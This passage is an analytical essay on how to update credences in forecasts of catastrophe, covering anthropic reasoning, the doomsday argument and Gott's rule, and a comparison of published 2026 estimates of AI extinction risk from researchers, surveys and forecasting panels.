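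Bayes' rule shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose you give a new danger a 10% chance of being real before hearing of any alarm, and people would be alarmed 90% of the time if it were real. If they are also alarmed by 5% of harmless technologies, their alarm raises your credence to 67%. If that figure is 60%, their alarm raises it only to 14%. A record of false alarms can make public fear nearly worthless as evidence, but it can't push you below your initial 10%. It also doesn't refute an argument for the danger that you can check for yourself.

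The record also has to contain predictions that have failed. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* observes that the warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026 were nothing new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the subject in 2014. Earlier warnings would count against the new ones only if they had given a high probability of catastrophe by now. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's stronger claim that the forecasts of people worried about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". But Kokotajlo and Lifland found that measurable progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so that forecast was too fast but hardly a complete failure.

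The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, answers the general argument with a hypothetical case in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

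Suppose the doctor thinks the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The risk then rises from 5% for the first dose to 8% for the second, 14% for the third and 33% for the fourth. The patient had a 75% chance of still being alive before the fourth dose, so their survival to that point does not discredit the doctor.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to ageing leaders. Pundits' premature predictions of Fidel Castro's death were no reason to think he would live forever. Alexander admits to making this mistake over President Biden, when he dismissed new concerns about Biden's mental fitness because earlier ones had seemed wrong. He estimates that an old man has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year. After two years without checking, Alexander should have allowed for about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it, however unreliable the earlier critics had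 been.

Forecasters who warn of a small risk should also lose little trust when the event doesn't happen. Some people feared that each new type of weapon the United States sent to Ukraine might lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Suppose you give even odds to two theories, one that each new type carries a 2% risk and one that it carries none. After three new types and no nuclear response, your credence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%.

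Alexander agrees that people should stop listening to some warnings. His example is "Penny Panic", who says before every American election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more certain with each election, so her listeners have no rising danger to worry about, only her word. How quickly they should lose trust in her depends on the probability she gives. In this table, they start with even odds between Penny and a friend who thinks the risk is almost zero:

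| Penny's probability for each term | Credence in Penny after one safe term | After three safe terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 2% | Under 0.001% |

Alexander puts AI in the same category as the drug. He argues that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500, so the only question is when it will become dangerous. Critics who say that people worried needlessly about earlier, smaller models are therefore making the same mistake as the patient.

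This is convincing for dangerous abilities, which are close to inevitable if AI keeps improving, but less so for extinction. A large enough dose of anything will kill, but AI might become very powerful without ever wiping out humanity, so the never share for extinction could be large. A forecaster who has repeatedly given high probabilities of extinction by dates that have passed should lose trust at Penny's rate. Someone who gave each new model a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe should lose hardly any.

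### Old predictions about AI

The best-known study of whether AI forecasters deserve trust is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, reducing each to a single date. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered the predictions from writings going back to the 1950s. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert placed the arrival 16 to 25 years ahead. The share was similar for non-expert predictions, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

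One explanation for this cluster is that such a date is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but too far away to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

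They also concluded that experts were no different from non-experts, but this was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which Armstrong and Sotala had read as recording whether the predictor was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person making them, the groups did differ:

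| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but still thought experts were poor at predicting AI, because they disagreed widely, many of their predictions had failed, and people rarely become good at a task without feedback.

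The failed predictions are less damning than they seem because, until human-level AI exists, a list of predicted arrival dates can include failures but no successes. The field's past optimism can also be exaggerated. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and found some famous predictions doubtful. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

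Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and a single series of interviews. Their errors are therefore not independent and don't each count as a separate failure by the whole field.

The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts illustrate the test of revised dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosion in machine intelligence. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. None of his earlier dates had passed by then, so the years without such a machine can't alone explain the change. He must have decided that the problem was harder than he had thought,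 which was a reason to change his dates but not necessarily to doubt that such a machine was possible.

Sceptics have track records too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist of having doubted, at each new generation of GPT models since 2019, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Suppose a sceptic gives each new generation a 20% chance of being clearly better and an optimist gives it 80%. Four clear improvements should then multiply the odds that the optimist's view is the right one by 256. That would be a good reason to trust the optimist more about the next model, but it would be weak evidence about which of them is right about extinction.

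### How people worried about AI answered the charge in late 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a large step towards AGI. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. A journalist for MIT Technology Review then asked 20 people who work on AI safety whether they had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces the opening of the resulting article.

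Most of them said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than before, and some were relieved, but they were still worried. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that expectations had moved from many decades away to between a few years and 20 years away. She thought many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were possible only within 30 years.

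The critics called the forecasts wrong before most of the dates had arrived. In April 2025, for example, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. A disappointing model was evidence that AGI would come later, but hardly evidence about whether it would be safe.

Russell's answer is fair, but it does not defend a forecaster who did give early dates. Suppose Gita splits her 30% credence in such a forecaster equally between two cases. In the first, the forecaster is right about both the danger and the dates. In the second, the forecaster is right about the danger but expects it too soon. Gita gives catastrophe in the first five years a 70% chance in the first case, 7% in the second, and 2% if the forecaster is unreliable.

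| Possibility | At the start | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the danger and the dates | 15% | 5% |
| Right about the danger, but too early | 15% | 16% |
| Unreliable | 70% | 79% |

After five years without the predicted disaster, most of her remaining trust in the forecaster comes from the possibility that the forecaster is right about the danger but predicted it too early. Even so, her total credence that the forecaster is right about the danger has fallen from 30% to 21%.

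In January 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported, and that November it moved them much earlier. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who responded to the November update by estimating a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year, by killing people or in some other way.

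That forecast falls due in November 2027. If Gita gives Shlegeris a 30% chance of being reliable, and puts the risk of the disruption at 1% if he isn't, a year without the disruption should lower her credence in him only to 26%. If the disruption happens and she survives it, her credence should rise to 90%.

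## Whether our own survival can count as evidence

Ordinary updating lowers the credence in a doom hypothesis after every quiet period in which the catastrophe could have happened. Some people object that this cannot work for extinction, because anyone who does the updating must have survived. The objection has three steps:

1. Nobody observes their own extinction.
2. So anyone who checks whether humanity has survived is certain to find that it has, whether or not the doom hypothesis is true.
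3. Evidence that is certain under both hypotheses has a Bayes factor of 1, so survival tells us nothing.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this argument to defend people who predict the end of the world. They may be good at predicting it, since we can only notice their failures. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* similarly claims that we look at history through "alive-tinted glasses".

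Suppose Ivan starts with the forecast from the earlier example, a 50% credence that doom will come within 20 years, with the possible dates spread evenly over that period. After ten years without doom, ordinary updating lowers his credence to 33%. If his survival is not evidence, his credence stays at 50%.

### The firing squad

The objection goes wrong at the third step, which treats survival itself as certain. Ivan is certain to find humanity alive if he checks, but he might not have survived to check. Ignoring other causes of death, his chance of being alive after ten years was 50% if the hypothesis is true and 100% if it is false. The Bayes factor is therefore 1/2, as in the ordinary formula.

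The philosopher John Leslie illustrated this with a story about a firing squad, which *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument* retells. A dozen expert marksmen fire at a prisoner from a few metres away, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but would be foolish to conclude that there is nothing to explain. If each marksman misses by accident 1% of the time, the chance of twelve accidental misses is 1 in 10^24. Even if the prisoner had put the chance that they would all miss on purpose at one in a billion, a deliberate miss is now by far the better explanation.

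Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, traces the mistake to what people treat as background information. If the prisoner takes being alive for granted, its probability is 100% on either theory. Treating evidence this way would make any of it worthless. For example, someone who took it for granted that the light in a flatmate's hall was on could learn nothing from seeing it on.

Leslie's story comes from a debate about why the laws of physics allow life, and philosophers disagree about whether it applies to that question. One difference is that the prisoner was alive before the shots, but nobody existed before the universe did. Ivan is like the prisoner, because he wrote down his credence before the ten years began.

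We can check his answer by imagining 1,000 worlds like his, with the doom hypothesis true in 500 of them. After ten years, the catastrophe has destroyed 250 of those 500, leaving 750 worlds. The hypothesis is true in 250 of the 750, or a third. If Ivan planned from the start to say 50% after surviving, he would also violate conservation of expected evidence, because his expected later credence would be 62.5% instead of 50%.

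### The anthropic shadow

A more careful version of the objection concerns the geological record of past impacts and eruptions, which scientists count to help estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes. Nobody could find traces of a recent disaster that would have prevented humans from existing, such as the impact of a 100-kilometre asteroid in the last million years. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this gap and argued that it makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are. They thought the problem affected risks that scientists estimate mainly from Earth's history. It would matter much less for a collision with a black hole, since astronomers can estimate that risk from what they know about the surrounding stars.

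In the simplest example given by Ćirković and colleagues, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. The chance that it happens and humans survive is therefore 5%, and the chance that it does not happen is 50%. Only 5/55, or one in eleven, of the histories with survivors include an eruption, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their own history. The factor grows as eruptions become deadlier, and for an event that would certainly kill everyone, they wrote, "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

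A well-known argument that particle colliders are safe is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody would be here to make it if cosmic rays had caused such a disaster.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors will have seen unusually few eruptions for any given eruption rate. But a geologist knows the history and has to infer the rate. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each million years is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Suppose also that humans or their ancestors have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and that the record shows exactly one eruption in the last 11 million years.

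| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Bayes factor for 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for 11 million years | 0.14% | 39% | 281 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 0.26 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 |

Among survivors, a record of one eruption favours the higher rate by a factor of about 4, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. They left out that surviving for so long favours the lower rate by a factor of 281. Together, the two facts favour the lower rate by a factor of 72. A coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses gives exactly the same factor, even though survival plays no part in that case.

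The danger of an eruption doesn't affect the estimate of the eruption rate, because the chance of surviving one eruption is 10% whatever the rate. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin to measure its bias while his dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

Commenters on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argued over a similar example, in which a blue tile may turn red if the coin lands heads. One thought the answer would change if an assassin killed everyone with a red tile, because the survivors would know their estimates were too low. But a given series of tosses that ends with a blue tile is just as probable whether the people with red tiles die or go home, so those with blue tiles should draw the same conclusion about the coin in both cases.

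Thomas also imagines two people who study Earth's eruptions. Jack lives on Earth, where a fatal eruption would have prevented his birth, and Jill lives safely on Mars. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Suppose the two share all their information, including the fact that they both exist. The only relevant difference is then that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should agree with Jill.

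The essay about "alive-tinted glasses" supports its case with a simulation of 100,000 worlds. In one version, average observers estimated the chance of the most severe survivable disasters at about half its true value. But the simulation fixes the true rates in advance, so, like the factor of 5.5, it shows what survivors would see at a known rate but not how they should estimate an unknown one.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the supposed bias by using the date Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They calculated with 95% confidence that such events happen on average at most once every 2.5 billion years. Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's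 formation date* (2005) that an asteroid, for example, can only destroy a planet that already exists, so the formation date can't show how often such disasters happen.

Thomas finds the simple method better even for an event that would also stop planets from forming. Treating all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as free of such events gives an upper limit of one every 4.5 billion years, at the same level of confidence. He also thinks the earlier limit on natural extinction risk, which was based on *Homo sapiens*' long survival, needs no correction of this kind.

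### When selection does distort the evidence

Selection is a problem when someone chooses cases by their outcome. In another of Thomas's examples, David finds ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because David chose people who had already lived that long. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it.

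A forecaster who writes down a credence and then waits is like someone who picks people while they are young, before knowing who will survive. Ivan did the same, so he did not select his world for having survived. Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow for ancient asteroid impacts therefore has no reason to ignore Ivan's ten quiet years.

Ivan has to avoid counting quiet years twice. Suppose that in 2026 he first considers the danger of nuclear war, and he chooses a low credence partly because no such war has happened since 1945. His credence already reflects those years, so he should apply the survival function only to the years after 2026.

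### Gott's rule

Some people have tried to use our position in time to predict when humanity will end, without a theory of any particular danger. The physicist Richard Gott developed one such argument after visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special time, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that half, and a third as long at the end. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

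His rule gives anything a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting for at least another Y times its current age. Its 95% range for how much longer humanity will last runs from the 5,100 years mentioned earlier to 7.8 million years.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, tried Gott's rule on cases with familiar answers. If you meet a woman at her 50th birthday party, the rule gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves also collected the ages of 24 of his colleagues' dogs. Six were over ten years old, and the rule gave each of them a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour.

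Caves found that the rule misuses the idea of a random visit. Suppose a wall is equally likely to last 10 years or 40 years. If you visit the site on a random date and find a wall, you should favour 40 years by 4 to 1, because a wall that lasts four times as long is four times as likely to be there when you visit. Then you learn that the wall is in its eighth year. The chance that a visit during the wall's life falls in that year is 1 in 10 if it lasts 10 years and 1 in 40 if it lasts 40, so learning its age favours 10 years by 4 to 1. The two factors cancel, and each lifespan is again 50% likely.

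Learning the age of something therefore rules out only lifespans shorter than that age. The probabilities of the remaining lifespans keep the same ratios and are scaled up to total 100%, as in the ordinary formula for quiet years. Gott's argument includes the factor that favours a short life but omits the one that favours a long life.

Gott's rule does give correct predictions for someone who starts with no idea of any relevant time scale, which requires their probability of a lifespan longer than T years to fall in proportion to 1/T. Nobody believes this about dogs or individual people. Caves doubts that this belief is right for humanity either, since our survival probably depends on what we do.

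### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter and John Leslie used births instead of years. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total who will ever be born is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. At today's rate of about 140 million births a year, humanity would reach the smaller total in roughly 700 years.

Suppose you give the smaller total a 5% chance, then consider your own place in the order of births. If you were equally likely to be any human who ever lives, your chance of being about the 100-billionth is 1,000 times higher with the smaller total than with the larger one. The odds on the smaller total rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, a probability of 98%. You now think humanity will probably end within centuries, even though you have learned nothing about nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI.

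The argument depends on the *self-sampling assumption*, that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist, including those in the past and future. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends this as something people already do. For example, if you don't know your blood type, you assume it is probably a common one.

Critics often ask who counts as an observer, since the answer could change the result. Simpson replies that the number of people born south of your birthplace gives a rough estimate of the number born north of it, whether you count people in one country or in the whole world. But Simpson argues against choosing a group because you are close to its edge, and so thinks it would be a mistake to predict an early end for humanity from the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons.

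A second criticism is that people long ago could have used the same argument and been badly wrong. Simpson accepts this, because a method with 98% confidence should fail for 2% of the people who use it.

### How the shift can cancel

The *self-indication assumption* says to reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers. Your existence then makes a world more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. In the example above, it first favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000:

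| What you take into account | Odds on 200 billion against 200 trillion | Credence in 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the dangers | 5 : 95 | 5% |
| Your existence | 5 : 95,000 | 0.005% |
| Your place in the order of births | 5,000 : 95,000 | 5% |

The doomsday argument leaves out the middle row. The two effects cancel as they did for the wall, where finding the wall there favoured a long life and learning its age favoured a short one.

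Many people find the self-indication assumption hard to accept because of what it implies about the universe. If two theories fit the evidence equally well but one predicts a trillion times as many observers, the assumption favours the one with more observers by a trillion to one. In a similar example from Simpson, someone spreads credence evenly over the orders of magnitude of a civilisation's population, up to 10^100. After applying the assumption, the person is 99% sure that the population is between 10^98 and 10^100.

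The self-sampling assumption has strange consequences too. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether humanity ends at 200 billion births or continues to 200 trillion. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, your place in the order of births should make you 99.9% sure that the coin will land on the side that ends humanity early.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from the principle that people should usually match their credences to the chances they know. Someone who knows who they are and that a coin is fair should give each side 50%, even if the result affects how many people will live. This reasoning also avoids the doomsday argument's conclusion without requiring anyone to treat their own existence as evidence for a crowded universe. Thomas sees no reason why ordinary reasoning about a coin should depend on how many people will live. He acknowledges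 that other philosophers dispute this, and the disagreement also affects his treatment of the anthropic shadow.

A related argument begins with how important our time seems to be. If people alive now may decide humanity's whole future, they are among the most important people who will ever live. This seems very unlikely in advance, so perhaps there is little future left to decide. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) concludes that we don't have to accept this version, even though it avoids the crucial flaw in Carter and Leslie's argument.

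### If there are many civilisations

The result also changes if the universe contains many civilisations. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) assume that some civilisations die early and others survive to produce far more people. Both kinds have a 100-billionth member, so your place in the order of births does not show which kind you belong to. But if most civilisations were long-lived, nearly all observers would come much later in the order. An early place is therefore evidence that most civilisations die early, and that ours probably will too.

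"Universal Doomsday" initially assumes that every possible share of long-lived civilisations, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely, which gives ours a 50% chance of being long-lived. Suppose a long-lived civilisation has R times as many members as a short-lived one. If R is large, learning that we are among our civilisation's early members lowers that chance to about 1/ln R, which is 7% when R is a million. The original doomsday argument would have lowered it to one in a million.

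The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If a civilisation has to survive two independent threats, and every survival rate is equally likely for each, its chance of being long-lived starts at 25% and falls to about 1%. The result also requires rejecting the self-indication assumption, because accepting it would leave the starting chance unchanged. Gerig and colleagues disagree about whether to accept it.

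Simpson calculated a yearly risk of extinction instead. If r people have been born so far, his formula gives humanity an r/(r + b) chance of producing at least b more. This is Gott's rule with births in place of years. With 100 billion births so far and 140 million more each year, the initial risk is 0.14% a year. Simpson then allowed the number of past births to be up to three times higher or lower, and obtained a risk of about 0.2% a year, or 13% by 2100. By this reasoning, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 more years.

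For these figures, Simpson assumes that the birth rate stays constant and that civilisations' total populations follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very large and most are much smaller. Simpson also assumes that the smallest population could be of any order of magnitude. The estimate uses no evidence about particular dangers.

Simpson argues that the result holds under both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. For a given total number of observers, a universe with many small civilisations would contain many more people with a birth rank like ours than a universe with a few huge ones. But this argument treats the total number of observers as independent of how large each civilisation becomes, so larger civilisations must be rarer. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, a longer future for each one adds later observers without removing any early ones, and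 the self-indication assumption cancels the shift. Fixing the number of civilisations seems more natural when one civilisation's survival does not affect how many others arise.

Our survival could count as evidence if civilisations spread between galaxies. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, consider a universe in which expanding civilisations leave less room for new ones. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to universes with many observers in our situation, and there are more such observers if few civilisations expand. Applying it means dividing the starting probability of each possible share of expanding civilisations by that share. If shares of 10% and 50% seemed equally likely at first, the lower one becomes five times as likely as the higher, and our own chance of expanding falls from 30% to 17%. This calculation assumes great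 uncertainty about how often civilisations arise. A civilisation might also fail to expand for reasons other than extinction.

### What this means for a dated forecast

None of these arguments supports the claim that quiet years give Ivan no evidence about his doom hypothesis. Suppose he adopts the self-sampling assumption alone and expects 1,000 times as many people ever to live if the hypothesis is false. His place in the order of births raises his starting odds on the hypothesis from 1:1 to 1,000:1, a credence of 99.9%. After ten quiet years, the ordinary formula halves those odds to 500:1, or 99.8%. His survival still counts as evidence, but it barely changes his credence because he was already almost certain.

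If Ivan accepts the self-indication assumption or Thomas's principle about known chances, he makes no such shift in this example. He can start with the 50% from his evidence about the danger, and ten quiet years lower it to 33%. Under the self-sampling assumption, he must first adjust both his credence and his timing distribution for his place in the order of births. He does this only once, because he already knew roughly when he was born and ten more years don't change that.

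## Comparing published forecasts and judging how far to trust them

In the autumn of 2026, several AI researchers said publicly how likely they think AI is to kill everyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it could do so "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

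Hubinger, Hinton and Turner all gave a figure for extinction over ten years, so readers can compare them directly. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two forecasts that are harder to compare. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% but gave no deadline, so his figure is closest to a long-run risk. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. A reader who accepts Williams's figure, but gives a slowdown a 50% chance and thinks it would cut the three-year risk to 10%, would forecast an overall risk of 40%.

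In September, Turner had also given a probability of one in three, but for an AI takeover with no deadline. A takeover could leave people alive, and could come after 2036. Taken literally, the two statements agree only if nearly every takeover would happen within ten years and kill everyone. Turner called his estimate intuitive, so he probably did not mean it that exactly.

### "Within the next decade" and "by 2030"

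Several reports changed Hubinger's deadline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) puts 2030 in its title and questions why anyone would pay into a pension with those odds. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates the forecast as "by 2030". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in the article. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, kept the original wording. The mistake may come from confusing Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's, "the end of the decade", which does mean 2030.

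If the hazard is constant, a forecaster can move a probability q from a period of T₁ years to one of T₂ years with this formula:

1 − (1 − q)^(T₂/T₁)

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.0% a year. Mid-September 2026 to the end of 2030 is only 4.3 years, and a 10% risk over that period is about 2.4% a year. Mistaking the ten-year deadline for the end of 2030 therefore more than doubles the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years implies 4.4% by the end of 2030. The Irish Times put humanity's odds of still existing by 2030 at "almost 90%", but on these assumptions they were about 96%.

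The true figure could be even higher. Hubinger thinks today's chatbots pose a low extinction risk and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. If the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, a 10% risk over the decade implies only a 1.9% risk before the end of 2030.

### Fixed and rolling deadlines

In a forecast made in September 2026, "within the next decade" can mean by September 2036 or within a ten-year period that moves forward with the calendar. If the hazard is constant and the doom hypothesis is certain to be true, someone who says 10% in 2026 should, after five years without a catastrophe, say 5.1% for the 2036 deadline but still 10% for the following ten years.

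If the risk stays at 10% for every decade, it comes to 65% over a century, since 0.9^10 is about 35%. Few people who quote a ten-year figure say whether they expect the same risk in each later decade. Every forecaster in the next table gives extinction a 10% chance in the first decade, and all but the one in the first row assume a constant hazard if the doom hypothesis is true.

| Credence in the doom hypothesis | Yearly risk if it is true | Risk in the second decade, if the first is quiet | Risk over a century |
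|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, certain to happen within ten years if true | Depends on the dates | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 45% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 10% | 65% |

The first row suits someone who thinks superintelligence must arrive soon and that the danger lies in that single transition, while the last row suits someone who is sure the danger is permanent. The ten-year figure alone doesn't show which view a forecaster holds, so a reader needs to find that out before scaling the figure up to a century.

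### Panels and surveys

The most detailed current forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its May–June 2026 round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. That threshold is more than 800 million deaths, which is still short of extinction.

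The institute had asked much the same question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people took part. In September 2026 it also began publishing forecasts by AI models, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces. These are the medians for an AI catastrophe on that scale:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
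|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

(The 2026 superforecasters' medians are from a Bloomberg report that Insider.gr published in Greek.)

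The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold between 2022 and 2026, even though the time left had shrunk from about eight years to less than five. The yearly risk it implied therefore rose by a factor of about 17. The experts' long-range figures fell by more than half, but they came from two different groups of experts, so the fall does not show that anyone changed their mind.

The 2026 experts answered before the November evidence about the pace of AI progress at Anthropic was available. The institute defines "rapid" progress as AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. A reader who now expects this should use the experts' "rapid" row instead of their overall medians. Doing so raises the figure for 2050 from 2% to 5%.

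The AI models put the chance of catastrophe in the next 12 months at 0.01%, so nearly all of their 0.47% for 2030 falls after that. Their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Less than two weeks after the launch, the economist Tim Harford gave their combined figure for 2050 as under 5%, while the launch announcement gave 6%. The forecasts may have changed in between, since the models repeat them every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

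Surveys of AI researchers more often leave out the deadline. In the largest, 1,321 researchers in 2023 estimated the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The organisers surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not released the results when they published AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

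In a newer survey, from October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it is that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% said "very plausible" and 33% "somewhat plausible", according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). These percentages are shares of researchers, not probabilities of doom, and a researcher who put the risk at 2% might still call it "very plausible".

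A low threshold for catastrophe can also produce an alarming probability. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, whereas Hubinger's 10% was for the death of everybody.

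### Converting to one event and one date

To compare the panels with Hubinger, a reader needs each panel's probability of extinction by September 2036. About 5.7 of the 20 years in 2031–2050 fall before that date. If the experts' 1.7% probability for those 20 years is spread evenly, their figure for September 2036 is the 0.3% for the years before 2031 plus 5.7/20 × 1.7%, or about 0.8%.

AI cannot kill everyone without killing more than 10% of people, so experts who hold the median view cannot put the probability of extinction by 2036 above 0.8% without contradicting themselves. Hubinger's figure is at least 13 times higher.

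To go further, the reader has to estimate how often a catastrophe on that scale would end in extinction. The 2022 tournament asked about both events. By 2100, the superforecasters gave 2.1% to the death toll and 0.38% to extinction, a ratio of about 18%. For the AI experts the figures were 12% and about 3%, a ratio of 25%. Applying the superforecasters' ratio to their 2026 successors, and the experts' ratio to the experts and the AI models, gives:

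| Forecaster | More than 10% of people dead by September 2036 | Extinction by about then |
|---|---|---|
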